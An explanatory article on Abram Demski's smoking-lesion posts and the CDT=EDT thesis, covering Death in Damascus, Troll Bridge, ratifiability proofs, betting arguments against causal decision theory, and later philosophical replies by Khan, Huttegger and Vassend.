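A predictor's overall accuracy doesn't reliably show which case an agent is in. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes 99% of the time, a predictor that always predicts "both" is right 99% of the time, even though its prediction doesn't depend on the draw. EDT therefore two-boxes against this predictor. The agent needs to know whether anything in its situation correlates with the draw itself, and whether the correlation is strong enough to matter given the stakes.

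The stakes are less uneven for the two copies. If they share their random bits with probability r and otherwise draw them separately, cooperating is better than defecting when 2r exceeds (1 − r)(1 + c), where c is the probability that each copy cooperates. EDT begins to cooperate when r passes 1/3, and cooperates as often as exploration allows once r reaches about 1/2.

So the argument relies on randomness that nothing else in the world can track. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski later called the assumption that an agent's randomization works as intended "the hardest one to swallow".

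### Death in Damascus

The post's main example of an unavoidable predictor is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who says they have an appointment the next day. Death has already predicted whether the traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and chosen that city, and the traveller dies if both are there. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) analyses a version in which Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

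An EDT agent expects to die in either city. It values staying at 0 and fleeing at −1, so it stays. Knowing its own policy makes no difference, because Death foresees even a random choice. A CDT agent that expects to stay with probability p values staying at 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000p − 1. These are equal when p = 0.5005, so it settles there and randomizes. It dies every time, and nearly half the time it also pays a dollar to flee. Demski compares this to frantically randomizing in the hope that Death will fail.

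Tickle defenses based on deliberation also have problems here. Khan examines a model by the philosopher Simon Huttegger in which an EDT agent keeps revising its beliefs as it deliberates, until it sees its act as independent of the state of the world. The agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem however one specifies the deliberation, but in Death in Damascus the result depends on the specification, and Khan concludes that making it match CDT's would require questionable assumptions.

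In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed turned the problem into an argument against CDT by adding a coin that Death can't predict. In Soares and Levinstein's version, fleeing is now free and the coin costs $1. An EDT agent values either city at 0 and the coin toss at 499, so it buys the coin. A CDT agent never buys it, because its values for the two cities always add up to 1,000, so at least one city is worth 500 or more. The theories can disagree even if Death is an imperfect predictor. If Death has probability r of foreseeing a choice made without the coin, and is otherwise equally likely to be in either city, choosing a city without the coin has an evidential value of 500(1 − r). An EDT agent therefore buys the coin whenever r exceeds 0.002.

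Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT by questioning Ahmed's story. Ahmed doesn't explain how Death can foresee every choice but not the coin toss, and Lu argues that the case for buying the coin looks much weaker once one tries to explain this.

Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that a CDT agent that ends its deliberation undecided needs a tie-breaker, which may be as random as the coin. The result depends on which of the two Death can foresee. The table below gives the average payoffs if survival is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee d. The figures for CDT and ordinary EDT are Schwarz's, and those in the last column come from applying Demski's argument to the same cases.

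| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT | EDT that knows its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − d | 5 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − d | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing its own policy helps an EDT agent in the top two rows. If Death can't foresee the tie-breaker, an agent that knows it is equally likely to go to either city expects an even chance of survival in each, so it has no reason to buy the coin.

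Ahmed's objection depends on the row in which Death foresees only the tie-breaker, but Schwarz denies that CDT recommends randomizing in that case. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee how the tie breaks, so remaining undecided is worth 0, while going straight to either city still has a causal value of about 5. An agent certain that it will buy the coin would rather save the fee and go straight to Aleppo. As with Plommer's contestant, no option is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it may be correct, and suggests that CDT either makes no recommendation or needs a further rule for choosing among unstable options. Buying the coin would be the best of them by one natural measure.

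### The Law of Logical Causality

Demski proposes to close the remaining gap by changing the causal beliefs CDT uses. Under the Law of Logical Causality, if conditioning on an event changes an agent's probability for its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. Demski intends the rule for agents that meet the ratifiability condition and so know their own policy.

If the predictor, Omega, is perfect, an agent that learns the opaque box is full becomes certain that it is about to one-box. It must therefore treat the prediction as an effect of its choice, so CDT one-boxes, as EDT does. If Omega can read only the agent's policy, learning what is in the box tells the agent nothing new about which action it will draw from that policy. The prediction remains a fixed fact, and both theories two-box.

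Death's location, like a perfect prediction, is treated as an effect of the agent's choice, because an agent that learned Death was in Aleppo would be sure it was going there too. CDT then stops randomizing and stays in Damascus to save the fee. In Ahmed's version, the same treatment leads CDT to buy the coin.

Soares and Levinstein reach these verdicts on Death for a different reason. An agent using their functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output, and Death's prediction depends on that output. But when Omega predicts from the algorithm and doesn't foresee any random draw, their agent takes only one box, while an agent that follows Demski's law takes both.

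The law doesn't change the robots' problem. If a smoke-lover knows it will smoke with probability 1 − ε, learning that it is on the hunter's list doesn't change that probability. Its type is still a cause of its decision, and it should smoke under both theories.

Demski notes that the result might be different for a lesion that acts like a trembling hand, making people smoke after they have decided not to. Suppose half of all agents have such a lesion, and agents who decide to abstain still smoke 20% of the time if they have it and 1% of the time if they don't. Learning that it had the lesion would raise an agent's probability of smoking, so under the law it must treat the lesion as an effect of smoking. The probability of the lesion is about 0.95 given smoking and 0.45 given abstaining. With the payoffs of the original example, smoking is worth about −85 and abstaining about −45, so an agent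 that plans to abstain sticks to its plan.

Under the law, CDT therefore makes the mistake critics had always attributed to EDT, since abstaining from smoking doesn't remove the lesion. Demski suggests the classification only tentatively and calls the whole structure "far from watertight".

### Troll Bridge

In the comments, a reader asked what the law implies about a problem from Sam Eisenstat, which Demski later explained in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and turning back is worth 0.

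The agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and gives probability zero to anything the axioms refute. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. This exception is meant to keep both actions possible so that the agent can compare them. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception. If the axioms are consistent, that never happens, so crossing should be safe.

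The agent refuses to cross anyway. If it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would value crossing at −10. It could then cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. So the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion and turns back. It would do so even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large reward. Forced exploration doesn't help either, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another dumb reason.

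Demski came to think of this as "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion, because it would cause both the agent's crossing and the harm. The agent's probability of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so under the law it should treat consistency as an effect of its action, even though turning back can't make arithmetic consistent.

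The reader wondered whether such a belief could ever get an agent into trouble. Demski suspected that the law can't be justified in Troll Bridge, but conceded that the agent there seems to get into trouble because it treats the consistency of arithmetic as something its action affects.

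## The CDT=EDT proof and the reception of the post

The third post ended with a call for a formal treatment, which Demski soon supplied in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* and later expanded. Demski begins by objecting that people often compare the two theories by giving CDT a causal model and EDT a set of probabilities, without checking that both describe the same situation. Demski gives both theories the same Bayes net, a diagram in which each variable depends on its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing into it. A CDT agent reads the arrows as causes, while an EDT agent uses only the probabilities.

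Readers of the first post had noticed that CDT and EDT can disagree only if an agent hasn't observed every parent of its action. In Newcomb's problem, the unobserved parent is usually a node for the agent's abstract algorithm.

### The theorem

Demski places a decision node D between the hidden causes and the action A. The value of D is the agent's mixed strategy, and the theorem makes four assumptions about it:

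- The agent gives more than a minimum probability only to actions with the highest expected utility, as its own theory calculates it.
- Every action has at least probability ε.
- The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its actions.
- D is the only parent of A, so nothing else influences the random draw.

Under these assumptions, CDT and EDT allow the same mixed strategies. The proof restates the third post's argument in terms of the diagram. Both theories treat the action's effects alike, and the only path from A back to a hidden cause runs through D, which the agent already knows. Cutting the arrow from D to A therefore doesn't change the expected utilities.

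The theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will make the same choice. In the reversed lesion problem, smoking and abstaining are both stable, so a CDT agent could settle on one and an EDT agent on the other.

The result also depends on the agent comparing actions, even though it selects a mixed strategy. An EDT agent that compared whole strategies would one-box against a predictor that reads its strategy, because choosing the one-boxing strategy is excellent evidence that the opaque box is full. One commenter similarly objected that an EDT agent searching for the best strategy will still treat its selection as evidence about what caused that selection. Demski defends comparing actions on the grounds that an agent that knows its strategy can't condition on having a different one, since the alternatives have probability zero. He concedes in a footnote that this reasoning is "much too fast",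 which matters because this step removes the cooperation and one-boxing that people value EDT for.

### Approximate self-knowledge

Few agents could know their policy exactly, so Demski also proves a version with a margin of error. The agent rules out any policy that gives some action a log probability more than a small amount δ from the true one. The action can then provide only slight evidence about hidden causes. If δ is 0.01, it can change the odds of a hidden cause by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 1.02, which could raise a belief of 50% to about 50.5%. In the lesion example with invented numbers, abstaining becomes attractive only if the probability of the lesion differs by more than 0.1 between the two actions, so this agent smokes.

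The robots need even less precision. In their old equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoked at 1.5 times the rate of the others, a logarithmic difference of about 0.41. A smoke-lover with a margin of error smaller than that would know that it didn't have the other type's policy, and the equilibrium would collapse.

This version replaces forced exploration with continuity, meaning that a small change in the agent's beliefs can cause only a small change in its policy. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one policy that the agent would choose if it believed it would choose that policy. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best may have no such policy, as matching pennies showed. But continuity does not guarantee that the equilibria of a given CDT agent and a given EDT agent are close together.

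### Can an agent trust its own randomness?

One could object that the fourth assumption builds CDT into EDT. CDT treats an action as cut off from its causes, and the theorem assumes a random draw that actually does depend only on the policy.

Demski replies that an agent learns what its actions cause by trying them. If a hidden factor influences its random choices, the agent can't run independent experiments, and it will mistake the resulting correlation for an effect of the action. So where the assumption fails, a CDT agent that learned from experience would have the wrong causal diagram.

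A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the average reward that follows each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that knows its policy but not its random draws. It can't settle on one-boxing, because its occasional exploratory two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. In general, if such a learner settles on a policy while still exploring, its estimates come to match the value of each action given that policy, so the policy must be ratifiable. If the predictor also foresees each draw, the opaque box is empty whenever the learner tries two-boxing, so the learner comes to prefer one-boxing, as if its choice filled the box.

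This supports Demski's account of what agents will come to believe, but doesn't show that those beliefs are true. An agent with the trembling-hand lesion could learn from experiment that smoking is correlated with having the lesion, and still be wrong to think that abstaining would remove it.

Demski admits that the reply is weak, and that the assumption requires "an absurd degree of trust" in the agent's randomization. The expanded post therefore drops mixed strategies. D now stands for the agent's estimate of its own action probabilities, and the agent takes whichever action looks best given that estimate. In rock-paper-scissors against a good predictor, a player who expects to play rock worries that the predictor will play paper, so she switches to scissors, and she keeps switching in this way until time runs out. She ends up unsure what she will do, even though she never randomizes.

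The screening-off argument now works only under a different kind of continuity, where nearly identical estimates imply nearly identical probabilities for the hidden causes. Suppose an agent knows that its estimated chance of playing heads is within 0.001 of one half, and it plays heads whenever the estimate is below one half. If a gene puts carriers just below one half and everyone else just above it, playing heads proves that the agent has the gene, however narrow the margin.

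Demski returned to the assumption in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (2018), where a commenter imagined two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart and with the same information. Each copy's action is perfect evidence about the other's, but the two actions can't cause each other. Demski answered that his version of CDT uses logical causality, so each copy should see itself as controlling the other. Each copy then has a workable diagram of its own, but no single diagram can contain arrows in both directions, because Bayes nets don't allow loops.

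### What Demski concluded from the proof

Demski concludes that agents with enough introspection have only one notion of what would happen if they acted differently, which goes beyond what the theorem alone supports. He finds this notion disappointing because it leads agents to two-box against realistic predictors and defect against copies. He thinks other tools, such as updateless reasoning and bargaining, have to handle those problems.

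Demski calls the proofs "just versions of the tickle defense" and doesn't present the mathematics as new. Philosophers already knew that CDT and EDT agree for ideally introspective agents, but they still distinguish the theories because, as Lewis argued, some agents lack such introspection. For Demski, the remaining question is whether advanced AI systems will face a fundamental barrier to introspection. Demski thinks they probably won't, and cites a line of positive results that ends with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it runs. A logical inductor comes to know its own probabilities accurately. But these results are about idealized reasoners and leave open whether any particular AI system will know its own policy.

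In a note on one version of the post, Demski is much less optimistic about the whole project. A discussion had drawn Demski's attention to XOR Blackmail, in which an honest predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has already struck the recipient or the recipient will pay, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there has been no disaster, while a CDT agent refuses because paying can't undo one. The theorem's diagrams don't allow for such a letter, which both influences the action and depends on it. Demski had expected to dismiss cases like this by saying that no one could learn their causal structure through experiment. But it seems clear that paying doesn't prevent the disaster, and Demski couldn't say where that causal knowledge comes from.

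### Arguments from learning and betting

Part 1 also tried to remove the need for exploration, because exploring can be disastrous. In Demski's example, an agent suspects that doors of a certain shade of red hide monsters that would destroy the universe. If it explores, it will eventually open one. Jessica Taylor had proposed a version of EDT that defines the value of an untaken action as a limit, using an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less. With this definition, Demski's theorem no longer needs a minimum probability for each action. Taylor's construction also shows that the required self-knowledge is possible. However, it doesn't ensure sensible values, because agents in the sequence may behave wildly in the very rare cases that determine the limit.

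In Part 2, published on 9 October 2018, Demski used an argument about learning to support the thesis. He argued that an agent shouldn't be able to find a systematic correction to its predictions about what its actions would bring. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against someone who sees its move first. It always gets 0, although the move it didn't make would have earned it 1. A CDT agent ends up choosing whichever move it least expects of itself and values each at 1/2, even after thousands of losses. If it could decline to play and receive 1/4, it would still play. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4.

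Sam Eisenstat, whose theorem on self-trusting agents prompted the example, regards such a game as an unfair environment in which no agent could do well. Demski instead blames the CDT agent's predictions. The option to decline supports Demski's reading, because it lets an agent with accurate expectations do better.

Demski suspected that a bookmaker could exploit the same error, and *Dutch-Booking CDT* shows how in Death in Damascus. When the agent chooses a city, it can also pay 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. CDT gives it an even chance of survival, so the bet has an expected profit of 0.5. Once the agent has acted, it treats its choice as evidence and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers 0.5 for the right to the 3 units, and the agent accepts. It loses 0.5 whether or not it survives. The agent can foresee the second trade, but the bookmaker will offer it in any case,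 so the agent still has no reason to refuse the first.

A commenter objected that the argument works for Death in Damascus but not for every disagreement between CDT and EDT. Suppose an agent prefers the left path to the right, and would go right only if a cosmic ray scrambled its circuits. Going right would then be terrible news, though it would do little harm. A bet large enough to make the agent go right would also make going right an ordinary choice, so it would no longer be bad news. Demski answered with bets too small to change the choice, on which the agent loses about a millionth of a unit. The possible loss shrinks towards zero as an action becomes less likely, and the argument fails for an action with zero probability.

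Oesterheld and Conitzer make a related argument in their journal article *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). They describe one choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a sequence of choices in which the loss is certain. Demski says that correspondence with Oesterheld improved *Dutch-Booking CDT*.

### Why Demski gave up the thesis as the best account

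By January 2019, Demski had changed his mind because of actions with probability zero. *CDT=EDT=UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) discusses a transparent version of Newcomb's problem with $100 in a small box and either $1,000 or nothing in a large one. Omega simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega shows the real agent two full boxes. Otherwise the real agent finds the large box empty.

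A real agent that sees two full boxes can infer with certainty that it will take only one. Demski often thought of exploration as a rule against taking any action the agent is nearly certain to take, and here that rule would force the agent to take both boxes. The problem also requires the agent to believe that an agent disposed to take both boxes would never really have seen them full, which it cannot learn by conditioning or experiment.

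Demski's preferred solution was to let the agent doubt what it sees, since it might be the simulation. Suppose the agent cares about the real agent's money and thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Taking one box gains at least $900 if the agent is the simulation and costs $100 if it is real, so even a CDT agent takes one box. The Bayes nets in the theorem rule out this reasoning, because an agent in them treats whatever it has observed as true. Demski concluded that much of the CDT=EDT thesis's appeal came from one way of representing decision problems.

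*CDT=EDT=UDT* favors a framework of Taylor's in which an agent may be in any of several situations that look the same to it. With suitable rules for assigning probabilities to those situations, both CDT and EDT can choose as an updateless agent would. This also undid the separation Demski had relied on between the thesis, which explained what actions lead to, and updateless reasoning, which repaired the bad results. The betting argument counts against CDT because CDT works against its own earlier choices, but both CDT and EDT do that in other problems, and the general remedy is to be updateless.

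The new equation was also too simple. A commenter described a driver who can't tell two junctions apart. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. The driver should always continue. But a CDT driver whose policy is to turn off believes it is at the first junction and expects that if it continued, it would turn off at the second and get 0, so it keeps its policy. Demski accepted Wei Dai's correction that, in this framework, updateless reasoning coordinates an agent's choices better than EDT does, and EDT does so better than CDT.

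Demski later added a note to *CDT=EDT=UDT* that begins "I no longer endorse the particular direction this post advocates". The note concerns that post's proposal to unify the three theories, and Demski still stands by most of the post's specific observations. The note doesn't withdraw "Smoking Lesion Steelman III".

In October 2020 Demski published a stricter betting argument for a more modest claim. Suppose CDT values an action at c and EDT values it at a lower value, e. Before the choice, a bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays c minus the agent's actual utility if it takes that action, and nothing otherwise. The agent expects to gain c − e if it takes the action, so it will pay some small price 2d. While choosing, it uses causal expectations and values the contract at zero whatever it does, so it sells the contract back for d, a net loss of d.

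One commenter replied that if the action has a positive probability only because the agent sometimes explores, the agent isn't choosing in the cases where the contract matters. Demski answered that a decision theory should give good advice to exploring agents too, and that CDT advises them to make the losing trades.

Demski took this argument to show that CDT's expectations should match EDT's for any action with nonzero probability, but not that EDT should replace CDT. Troll Bridge provided a reason to keep CDT because, according to Demski, a CDT agent can meet this requirement and still cross the bridge, while an agent that uses conditional expectations directly must turn back.

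### Deliberation in the philosophical literature

Philosophers have kept working on the same question, mostly through models of deliberation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger presents the model that Khan examines and concludes that the two theories agree more widely than people had thought, though not everywhere.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* explains how the model works. In an earlier model by Skyrms, an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem becomes more inclined towards whichever act looks better, and the correlation between act and prediction grows stronger as it deliberates. If it starts undecided, it ends up most likely to take one box. Huttegger separates the two processes. The agent's inclination still follows expected utility, but the probabilities of the state given each act converge as deliberation proceeds. Once they are equal, the expected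 payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. Huttegger allows that they may never become equal if, for example, the agent thinks the predictor knows more about its decision-making than it does.

Khan shows why Death in Damascus is harder. Suppose survival has utility 10 and the journey to Aleppo has utility −1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays, and y the same probability given that she flees. Staying has expected utility 10x and fleeing has 9 − 10y, so they are equal when x + y = 0.9. She prefers to flee when the sum is lower and to stay when it is higher. Even once x and y are equal, the better act still depends on whether their shared value is above or below 0.45.

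Khan thinks it most plausible that x and y move towards each other at the same rate, so their sum stays fixed and the starting beliefs determine the outcome. A traveller who thinks Death is 99% reliable starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, which sum to 1, and ends up certain to stay. Joyce's and Arntzenius's CDT agents instead flee with a probability slightly below one half. Huttegger's agent would reach that result only if it followed a different path and arrived at independence with exactly the right inclination.

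Demski's theorem avoids this problem by assumption. Khan's traveller ends up certain that she will stay, yet thinks there is a 50% chance that Death is in Aleppo. If she knew that her policy was to stay and that Death had read it, she would expect Death in Damascus and want to flee. So her final state isn't ratifiable, and Demski's conditions exclude it. But the conditions don't explain how a deliberating agent would reach a state they allow.

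Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, raises a different objection, using ordinary examples without predictors. In these, the best act is clearly one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants. Vassend argues that EDT can't represent this, because on EDT an act is never optimal if the agent doesn't think it will influence the desired outcome. Sophisticated versions of EDT usually imitate causal reasoning by conditioning on whatever produces a misleading correlation, as with Eells's tickle, Jeffrey's ratifiability and Demski's known policy. Vassend argues that this method fails in these examples.

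Vassend's objection mainly concerns how agents justify their choices, especially when they lack precise probabilities. Demski's theorem starts from a complete set of probabilities, so the objection does not affect the proof. It does count against the broader claim that introspective agents need only one notion of what would happen if they acted differently.

### How readers received the post

The third lesion post attracted little discussion. Its main comment thread is the short exchange about Troll Bridge, and Demski did most of the later development. According to the introduction to the sequence *CDT=EDT?*, the project found that EDT "didn't always do what people claimed it did" in problems like Newcomb's. Part 1 of the October 2018 argument received 14 comments, and Part 2 received none.

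Other forum writers discussed the thesis more than the post itself. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), published two weeks after Part 2, studies asymptotic decision theory, a proposal for agents that learn, on the condition that the two theories agree. The tickle defense also circulates in its older form, without Demski's additions such as the known policy. In *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, the writer reasons that cancer is correlated with enjoying smoking and not with the act, concludes that EDT probably recommends smoking too, and then discovers that the argument already has a name.
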